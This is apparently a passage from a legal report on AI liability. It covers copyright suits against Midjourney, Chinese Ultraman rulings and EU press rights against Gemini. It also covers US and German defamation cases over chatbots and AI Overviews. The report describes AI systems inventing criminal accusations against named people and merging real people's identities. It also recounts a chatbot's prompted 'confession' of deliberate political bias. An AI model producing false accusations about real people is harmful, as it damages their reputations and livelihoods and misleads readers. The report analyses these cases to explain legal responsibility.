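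Midjourney's main defence is fair use. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) summarises its argument that the law has to allow some limited use of copyrighted material for people to create new technologies. This argument fits training, on which American judges have disagreed, better than outputs. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered a magazine's use of Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that the portrait's new look did not make this use transformative, because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. A generated Spider-Man poster for somebody's bedroom has much the same purpose as an official one. A picture that uses Mickey Mouse to mock Disney would have a better claim to fair use, but Midjourney would have to defend such pictures individually, and they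 are unlikely to be typical.

Midjourney also says that the studios do what they accuse it of. It argues that if they train models on other people's works, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair. It also raises the defence of "unclean hands", which is used against claimants who have themselves behaved improperly. Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that the studios' lead lawyer called the accompanying demand for documents a fishing expedition.

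The demand only partly succeeded. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their use of AI but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or privileged. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) explains that the studios had agreed to hand over documents about consumer generative AI, and the court did not require the same for their other AI projects. The studios could also withhold prompts that had not produced any picture in the complaint. Those failed attempts might have shown how hard it is to get Spider-Man from a vague prompt, which would help Midjourney argue that its users are responsible. Two weeks after the ruling, Midjourney asked for a review.

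The September 2026 order on Midjourney's training data covers its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and gives the studios' lawyers control of the copies of that data. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios may question that person. The studios should then be able to prove that Midjourney had access to each character and count how many pictures of it the company used.

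The studios want damages and an injunction. The injunction that Disney and Universal requested would stop Midjourney from offering its service without copyright protections, and Georgetown Law expected it to force at least a temporary shutdown. The statute caps damages at $150,000 for each work infringed, however many copies are made. Press coverage of the Warner Bros. complaint applied that maximum to each infringing output and compared it with Midjourney's 2024 revenue of about $300 million, which 2,000 outputs would use up. If those outputs infringed only 100 works, the maximum would be $15 million. To put Midjourney out of business through statutory damages, the studios would need to prove wilful infringement of a very large number of separate works.

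Kronstadt had not ruled on the *Cox* motion by mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors, and no court has decided whether the outputs infringe or whether fair use excuses them. In the artists' case against Midjourney and Stability AI, the judge has moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

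### The Ultraman rulings in China

Chinese courts have already decided cases about AI-generated pictures of Ultraman, a famous character from a Japanese television series. The company with exclusive rights to the character in China sued two AI services.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 against a website that offered image generation to paying members. When users asked for Ultraman, the site produced some pictures that shared his distinctive features and others that combined those features with new ones, such as long hair. The court held that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It also found that the operator had not taken reasonable care, because it gave copyright owners no way to complain, did not warn users about infringement and did not label the pictures as generated. The court ordered the operator to block prompts that produce Ultraman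 and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It did not order the deletion of training data, since the operator used another company's model.

The other service, in Hangzhou, let users upload pictures to train small add-on files for an image model and share them with other users. Some add-ons produced images of Ultraman. The Hangzhou courts found that the platform had not infringed directly, because users had supplied the pictures, but that it was liable for helping them infringe and had to pay 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. The judges reasoned that the platform should have known about the infringement and acted, because Ultraman was well known, the infringing add-ons were easy to see on the site, the platform made money from the service, and it could have taken measures against them.

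That reasoning depends on the platform's knowledge and inaction, so an American court applying *Cox* could not use it to hold the Hangzhou platform contributorily liable. The Chinese approach gives platforms a reason to act on infringement they can easily see. But the awards were so small that a large company could treat them as a running cost, and the order to block prompts probably matters more.

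### Chatbot answers from news articles

The European dispute between Like Company and Google concerns a chatbot's account of a news article. Like Company runs balatonkornyeke.hu, a free, advertising-funded website about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. Gemini described a 25-by-15-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), none of this was in the article.

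Like Company relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in the article. This right covers reproducing publications online and making them available to the public. It is meant to protect the investment in a publication, and Advocate General Szpunar stressed that it does not give publishers a monopoly on the news. A chatbot may repeat the fact that a singer wants dolphins in the lake, but the way the article tells the story is protected.

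Szpunar distinguished the copies that the service makes while retrieving an article from the answer that the user reads. The retrieval copies can infringe if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or an effective block on automated access. The publisher may then have a claim even if the answer contains only facts.

An answer based on a freely accessible article infringes the reproduction right if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Even a close paraphrase can infringe, because it can keep the article's structure and telling details. Making the article available to the public is a further infringement, which generally requires that answers to users' questions about the article systematically reproduce its expression in this way. To show this, a publisher would need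 to collect many answers, because a single such answer could be an accident.

Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles on the open web implicitly allow chatbots to use them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. His approach is closer to the Hangzhou decision than to *Cox*, since failing to take precautions can be enough to make the provider responsible.

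The dolphin answer probably does not infringe under these conditions, as Szpunar indicated. The website had no paywall, and an answer full of invented details can hardly reproduce the article's expression. The Hungarian court's request described chatbot responses with text "partially identical" to a publisher's website (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025)). Such responses would be a much better test.

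The substitution condition is sensible in principle but difficult to apply. If a chatbot gives the score of a football match, a reader who wanted only the score no longer needs the match report, but a score is a fact that anyone may repeat. Courts would have to distinguish readers a publisher lost because the chatbot reported the facts from readers it lost because the chatbot copied the writing. Publishers that depend on advertising lose the visit in both cases, so the right may not protect them from most of the harm they complain about.

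### What a user risks

Users can infringe copyright with a generated picture even if they have never seen the original. In the United States, anyone who reproduces a protected work, distributes copies or displays it publicly without permission is liable unless a defence such as fair use applies, and ignorance is not a defence. A magazine that unknowingly prints a plagiarised article is also liable. Unconscious copying counts as infringement too. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed an older song, while accepting that Harrison had not copied it deliberately.

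If the owner registered the copyright in time, a court can reduce statutory damages from the usual minimum of $750 per work to as little as $200 when the infringer was unaware of the infringement and had no reason to suspect it. Ignorance would be hard to argue for an image of Mario, but more believable for a drawing by an obscure illustrator that the model had memorised. A user who typed a character's name into the prompt and sold the result risks the higher maximum for wilful infringement.

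EU rules make a similar distinction. A court can order a person who did not know about the infringement to stop using the picture. The owner is entitled to damages if the infringer knew or had reasonable grounds to know about the infringement, although national law may also require innocent infringers to give up their profits or pay a fixed sum.

Generating a picture at home and never sharing it carries little practical risk, since the copyright owner is unlikely to find out. Publishing it or printing it on goods for sale is riskier. A small shop that puts a generated mascot on 500 shirts may have to withdraw them and pay the copyright owner, even if the AI company's liability for the same picture is still in dispute. A reverse image search before printing can reveal a near-copy, but it may miss a known character in a new pose.

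## How US courts test a false statement made by an AI system

In the United States, a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief would normally sue for defamation under state law. Copyright law offers no remedy for this harm. The Supreme Court has limited defamation suits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years.

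### How a model comes to accuse somebody

A language model can generate text that accuses a real person of a crime even when its training data mentions no such crime. It fills gaps in that data with whatever usually appears in the kind of document it is generating. Legal complaints name people and describe wrongdoing, so an invented summary of a complaint will tend to do the same.

A model can also confuse two people. The FBI once sent James Keene, then a prisoner, to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene is now suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Hall is serving a life sentence, and articles about the case name both men, so the model probably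 attached Hall's story to Keene. Something similar may have happened to Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. It says Google wrongly named it as a defendant in a state attorney general's lawsuit against several other solar firms, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025).

Retrieval doesn't reliably prevent these errors, because the model can misstate the contents of the pages it receives. Wolf River alleges that none of the sources Google linked to contained the accusation. Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had a life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not mention one. Links make an invented claim more convincing to the many readers who never click on them.

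The user's prompt can also push a model towards an accusation. The question "What was she convicted of?" assumes a conviction, and the model is more likely to name a crime than to correct the assumption. Repeating a request after the chatbot has replied that it cannot help may have the same effect.

OpenAI uses PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, to measure how often its models get such facts wrong. In April 2025 it reported a hallucination rate of 33% for its o3 model and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced both. The test counts errors of any kind, so it does not show how often a model falsely accuses someone of a crime. If a service answered ten million questions about people a day and falsely accused someone in only one of every 100,000 answers, it would still make 100 false accusations a day.

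### The elements of defamation in Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually summarized an imaginary case in which the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer was accused of embezzlement. It named this person as Walters, who had nothing to do with the real lawsuit.

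Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without a detailed explanation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes. After both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial if no important fact is in dispute.

Georgia defamation law requires a statement that a reader could reasonably understand as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. ChatGPT had named Walters, so the output was clearly about him. But Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen fabricated output from ChatGPT before. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link and that its information stopped before the date of the lawsuit. A notice below the text box, which OpenAI quoted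 in an earlier brief, warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". An expert for OpenAI also found contradictions and other warning signs in the output, according to the ABA Journal.

Cason also gave weight to the fact that Riehl did not believe the accusation. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that it was false, and he never published it. This is a questionable reason for finding that the statement had no defamatory meaning, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board and already had the real complaint and a press release about it. A landlord who asked a chatbot about a prospective tenant would not have that kind of background or documents.

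The warnings are the most disputed part of the ruling. The think tank AEI compares OpenAI's argument with the one that defeated the Reverend Jerry Falwell's libel claim against *Hustler* magazine, whose parody advertisement no reasonable reader would have believed. The comparison is limited because readers could tell the parody was a joke, whereas a false ChatGPT summary looks just like a true one. Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a story after admitting that it may not be true (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). Traditional defamation law supports his argument, because a person who says "I don't know if this is true, but he steals from his employer" can still be liable.

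The law professor Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that hardly anybody could win such a case if general warnings were always enough. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more and check its answers less. An AI company would then have some difficulty both advertising its product as reliable and arguing in court that nobody should believe its output.

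**Falsity.** The statement was plainly false. Other cases will be harder, because American law disregards small inaccuracies in a statement that is substantially true. Keene's amended complaint includes a September 2026 answer calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies having been a kingpin but did go to prison for a drug offence, so Google may argue that the answer is substantially true.

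**Publication** requires that the statement reach at least one third party, and Riehl was that person. The size of the audience affects the damages but is difficult to establish, because a chatbot generates a separate answer for each user and a plaintiff normally sees only the answers that somebody shows them.

**Fault.** Georgia requires a defamation plaintiff to show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher with similar skill and experience would have. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not rebut this. He mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, which applies however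 much care a company takes.

She was right that knowing a product makes mistakes is not enough to prove negligence, since every newspaper knows it will sometimes print an error. But a newspaper is supposed to check a particular accusation before printing it. A better-prepared plaintiff could call an expert to testify that a reasonable developer would make the program check, or decline to repeat, criminal allegations against named people. Relying on industry practice is also a problem, according to Goldman, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard by which a court then judges it.

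Walters also had to meet the higher standard of actual malice, knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of the truth, because Cason considered him a public figure at least on gun rights. His show attracts 1.2 million people per quarter-hour, and he can use it to answer false claims. The Supreme Court's minimum requirements depend on who the plaintiff is and what the statement concerns:

| Plaintiff and subject | Fault required to recover proven losses | Fault required for presumed or punitive damages |
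|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, public issue | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private person, public issue | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Set by the states, usually negligence | Less than actual malice can be enough |

**Damage.** Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. A false accusation of crime is traditionally defamation per se, meaning the law presumes harm, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires, and had not proved actual malice.

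Either the lack of fault or the lack of damage would have been enough to defeat Walters's claim, so the ruling on the warnings may matter less than it seems. The ruling also comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind judges elsewhere.

### Fault without a state of mind

The Supreme Court adopted the actual malice standard in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, to leave people who criticise officials some room for honest error. The standard depends on what the speaker believed, so a plaintiff suing a company has to prove that the people responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A model has no state of mind for a jury to examine, and nobody at OpenAI read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did.

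Some plaintiffs therefore rely on the company's design choices. They can argue that its engineers knew the product invented accusations and released it anyway, or that they chose not to add a safeguard that would have worked. But knowing that a model sometimes makes false statements about people falls far short of knowing that a particular sentence about Walters is false. A design deliberately biased against somebody would be different, but much harder to prove.

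A complaint sent to the company is more useful evidence, because staff who have read that the chatbot falsely calls a named person a murderer, and have seen proof, can no longer say they did not know. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), proposing that a company should be liable if it learns of a specific false statement and then fails to take reasonable steps to block it. He also suggested that private people with provable losses should be able to sue for negligent design, for example over a failure to check that a damaging quotation is real. He did not think general disclaimers should defeat either kind of claim.

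Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), preferred product liability, under which the main issue would be whether the chatbot's design was defective, and nobody's beliefs would matter. The Supreme Court, however, has not let plaintiffs avoid the actual malice standard by renaming their claim. Jerry Falwell lost his libel claim against *Hustler* but won damages for emotional distress, which the Court overturned in 1988 because he had not met that standard. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), opposed blanket immunity for AI but thought that liability would depend heavily on technical details and that plaintiffs would face many obstacles.

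Volokh's proposal fits existing law best, but it has two practical weaknesses. A model can repeat a blocked accusation in different words, so people can dispute what counts as a reasonable step. A company that fears liability may also block everything about anyone who complains, including true reports of misconduct.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI companies. In April 2025 he sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes Meta's output as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". Starbuck and Meta settled that August, before any court ruled on this point, and he then advised Meta about bias in AI.

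Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, asking for $15 million. A Google spokesperson said the suit mostly concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, which the company had dealt with in 2023 (PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). But the 22 statements Starbuck relies on, listed in Judge Meghan Adams's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), date from August to October 2025. Google's AI allegedly said that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault, was guilty of shooting a man in the leg, and had an ex-wife, who does not exist. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

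On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and let the case continue if it is reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win. This test is easier to meet than the one in federal courts, where the claim must be plausible.

Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anybody who received the statements. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who asked him about accusations they had seen. Adams accepted this for now, but Starbuck will eventually have to produce witnesses. Answers that only Starbuck saw do not count as publication, so it matters who typed the prompts.

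Google also cited *Walters*. Adams pointed out that Cason had decided that case with a full record of what Riehl saw and knew, while Adams had no evidence of which warnings, if any, Google had shown to people reading about Starbuck. Riehl's disbelief would not have been decisive in Delaware either, because the law there requires only that the recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that he believe it.

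Starbuck's most unusual allegation concerns actual malice. He says that Google's AI generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and a report that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. If Google had built its AI to defame him, the false statements would be intentional lies, the clearest form of actual malice.

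Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot he otherwise calls a habitual source of falsehoods, and that he probably got the confession by using manipulative prompts. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. She thought the AI might be able to examine its own design and might have reported it accurately.

The chatbot's confession is very weak evidence by itself. A model generates an admission the same way it generates any other text, and repeated questions about political bias make one more likely. Its weights do not contain a log of who received which answer, so the exactness of the figure 2,843,917 is no sign that it is accurate. The figure could be genuine only if Google had connected the chatbot to its internal records, and the company's engineers can easily say whether it had. Internal documents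 showing a plan to target conservatives would be real evidence, but Starbuck has not produced any.

His complaints to Google are more promising. He posted about Bard's errors on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day. He alerted Google on X again in February 2024. Google's legal department also received letters he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams let the actual malice claim continue based on these complaints together with the alleged confession, and counted the allegation that the AI invented its sources as further support.

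Google still has several counterarguments. The court did not have the letters, so it is unclear which accusations they mentioned. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter, which is little time to change a large system, although the last came more than two months later. Starbuck must also prove that the letters reached someone responsible for the AI's output, or that the legal department was itself responsible for it.

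Adams did not rule that Google defamed Starbuck or that AI output can be defamatory. Google had conceded the second point for the purposes of its motion.

### Complaints and lost contracts

Keene's federal case in Chicago also depends on what Google did after a complaint. Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of it to continue in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that an AI Overview still said in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. If he can prove this, Google received a specific correction and published essentially the same falsehood a year later. That looks like stronger evidence of actual malice than Starbuck's, although Keene also has to identify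 people at Google who knew.

In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. The argument is less convincing for a search engine than it was for ChatGPT in 2023, because Riehl chose to use a chatbot and pressed it for an answer after it had replied that it could not read the document. Someone who types a company's name into Google may not notice that a model wrote the summary at the top.

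Wolf River Electric has evidence of financial loss, which Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google about a lawsuit by the attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River sued in March 2025. Its complaint describes one customer who raised the accusations on 5 March, heard from the chief executive that they were false, and cancelled a $150,000 contract anyway. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

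The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. As a private plaintiff, it might need to prove only negligence to recover those losses, but it would still have to show that the AI Overview caused them. The $150,000 contract is good evidence because the customer gave a reason, but $24.7 million is a much larger sum, and Google can suggest other explanations for weak sales, such as competition or borrowing costs.

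The only reported ruling concerns which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025, and Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026. He ruled that Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving the case, because it had known since March 2025 that the claim exceeded the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. No state-court decision on the defamation claim had been reported by early December 2026.

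### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Someone harmed by a false Facebook post can therefore sue its author but usually not Facebook. This protection does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

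An AI company could argue that everything in its model comes from other people's texts, that the user starts each answer, and that the program only rearranges what others supply. Courts have accepted similar arguments about simpler tools. In 2009, a federal court in California protected Google from liability for software that suggested keywords to advertisers (cited in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026), in the same newsletter, discusses a newer case that may weaken this protection for companies that offer generative tools to advertisers.

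The Section 230 argument fails for an invented accusation because nobody else provided it. OpenAI's model generated the claim that Walters had embezzled money, which no website had made and Riehl had not suggested. Volokh takes this view too, and *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion in which he took part, discusses why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and a Munich court has provisionally held Google directly responsible for false AI summaries, according to the Australian university UTS (2026).

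Section 230 should matter more when someone else supplied the falsehood. If an AI Overview accurately quotes a defamatory blog post and links to it, the blogger provided the information, and Google's role is close to that of an ordinary search engine. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot that a neighbour is a burglar and asks for a leaflet saying so has supplied the accusation. But if the model changes "accused" to "convicted", that change is Google's contribution. Most of the current suits concern statements that, according to the plaintiffs, appeared in no source, which may be why the companies have relied on other defences. Google's motion against Starbuck did not raise Section 230, and none of Cason's three grounds in *Walters* involved it.

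Whether the First Amendment protects generated text is more disputed. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information and developers make expressive choices when they build a model. Critics answer that nobody at the company means anything by a particular output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause.

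If the First Amendment protected AI output, a public figure suing an AI company would have to prove actual malice, as in a suit against a newspaper. AI companies could still lose defamation cases, as newspapers do despite having full First Amendment rights. Without that protection, states could let public figures recover for negligence when the statement came from a machine, and Starbuck would not need to show what anybody at Google knew or intended. Adams did not have to consider this, because both sides argued the motion under the actual malice standard.

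## How European and other courts decide whose statement it is

In Germany, a company that finds a false accusation about itself in a Google summary can ask a court to ban the accusation without proving a loss or showing that anyone at Google was careless or knew it was false. The dispute is mostly about whether the accusation is Google's own statement or something Google found on other people's websites.

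### Direct and indirect infringers

German courts protect reputation through the right of personality, which they derive from the constitution. Companies have a narrower form of this right. The courts distinguish direct infringers from indirect ones, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. A blogger who falsely calls a baker a fraud, for example, is a direct infringer and has to stop. A search engine that lists the blog is an indirect infringer, because it only helps people find the accusation. It has to act only if the baker reports the page and the infringement is obvious at first glance.

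The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, adopted this rule for search engines in 2018. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without them and that no operator could check every page before listing it. Operators also have no contact with most authors, so they cannot investigate who is right. In 2013 the court had held Google responsible in principle for the search terms that its own autocomplete program suggested, but required Google to check them only after a complaint.

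A company can also become a direct infringer by adopting someone else's statement. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the company has taken responsibility for the statement.

### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026), which had earlier decided the GEMA song-lyrics case, issued the most detailed ruling on generated text. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 brands, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes technology and history books and magazines under the name GeraMond.

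On 20 January 2026, someone searched for Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It described the alleged scam, including subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and included advice on resisting demands for payment. Six days later, the search produced a different text, with a new accusation about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls.

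Both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. They also gave "Medienverlag24" as another name for Verlagshaus24, so the model probably merged businesses with similar names. Google's AI seems to have made a similar mistake when it attributed another man's life sentence to James Keene.

The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the publishers used its online form. A search on 10 February still returned similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

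### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

The judges pointed out that the overviews did much more than list links. The overviews answered the user's question with "Yes", summarised the search results in new words, and arranged them under headings that none of the linked pages contained. The court held Google responsible for the AI's output because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

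The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of changing names to avoid identification. This is the strongest part of the reasoning, because a company cannot pass on other people's information if nobody else provided it.

The judges also considered what would happen if they applied the search-engine rule. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never accused them of anything. Google would have to act only if the accusation was obviously unlawful, and it is rarely obvious to an outsider whether a publisher cheats its customers. Victims of less obvious falsehoods would therefore have nobody to sue.

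The court also found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. People can find their way around the internet with links alone, so an overview is convenient but not necessary. Google can also compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. PPC Land (2026) notes that the court carefully built this argument from higher courts' decisions, apparently with an appeal in mind.

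The judges left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. Such a rule would resemble Eugene Volokh's proposal for American law. But the judges refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm commentary, suggests that this refusal could affect search companies more than the classification of the text, because they would need staff or software able to investigate disputed claims.

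### The hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosting services from liability for information their users supply, as long as they do not know it is illegal and remove it promptly once they do. Google could not rely on this exemption in Munich, because its own system had composed the statements. This resembles the argument about Section 230 in the United States.

The exemption should still protect a platform on which a user posts a defamatory text written with somebody else's chatbot, because the platform is storing that user's post, whatever software produced it. But the Act lets courts issue an injunction ordering a hosting service to end an infringement, even when the service is exempt from damages.

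### Links, opinions and proof

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that, under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview also makes sense by itself, and these contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

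This differs sharply from *Walters*, in which the American judge relied on warnings and on what one well-informed reader believed. The German approach suits search summaries better, since most readers have no special knowledge of the subject. Links may not help them much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites a test by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

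German law also distinguishes facts, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions, which receive more protection. The court classified the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a judgment. Opinions do not have to be reasonable, but this one rested mainly on the invented connection with other companies, which an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association contradicted. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not reflect anyone's conviction.

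The court treated other accusations as factual claims, for example that the publishers demanded payment twice and could not be reached by telephone. Because these claims were damaging, Google had to prove them. Google submitted negative customer reviews as evidence, but the court held that anonymous complaints on review sites do not prove what they allege.

Two of the publishers' requests failed because the publishers did not disprove the claim that a company works with a debt collector. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to relieve them of having to disprove it.

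The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious way, on the ground that neither overview contained it. This looks like a mistake, because the German text reproduced in the judgment (LG München I, 2026) ends with a warning about Verlagshaus24 that makes this accusation in almost exactly those words.

### The order and the announced appeal

The court issued a preliminary injunction, a provisional order that does not require a full trial. The order is not limited to Germany. The disputed texts had already disappeared, but the judges thought they might return, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The court did not fine Google, but each violation of the order could cost the company up to €250,000. If Google did not pay, the court could detain its managers. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs.

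A Google spokesperson said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the company planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The judgment was not yet final on 12 June, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Bavaria's official case-law database listed no appeal at the end of August, but Google may have filed one that was not listed.

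### Other German rulings

| Court and date | Disputed AI text | Area of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Google's description of an operation | Competition law | Google won |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok's claim that a campaign group received federal money | Right of personality | xAI lost |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | A clinic chatbot's claims about its doctors' qualifications | Unfair competition | The clinic lost |
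| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Google's accusations against two publishers | Right of personality | Google mostly lost |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Google's lists of perfume imitations | Trade marks and unfair competition | Google won |

The Hamburg case is the closest to Munich. In August 2025 the chatbot Grok, replying publicly to a user of the social network X, listed the association Campact among organisations that depend on state funding. Campact denied receiving any such money. LG Hamburg (2025) issued an injunction against the company behind the account, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies as xAI. The judges held that the company had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account. They also thought users would give those statements particular weight, because Grok described its answers as fact-based. However, the ruling is short, the court held no hearing, and the company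 offered no evidence that the claim was true.

In the Hamm case, a beauty clinic's chatbot falsely told a user that the clinic's managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material.

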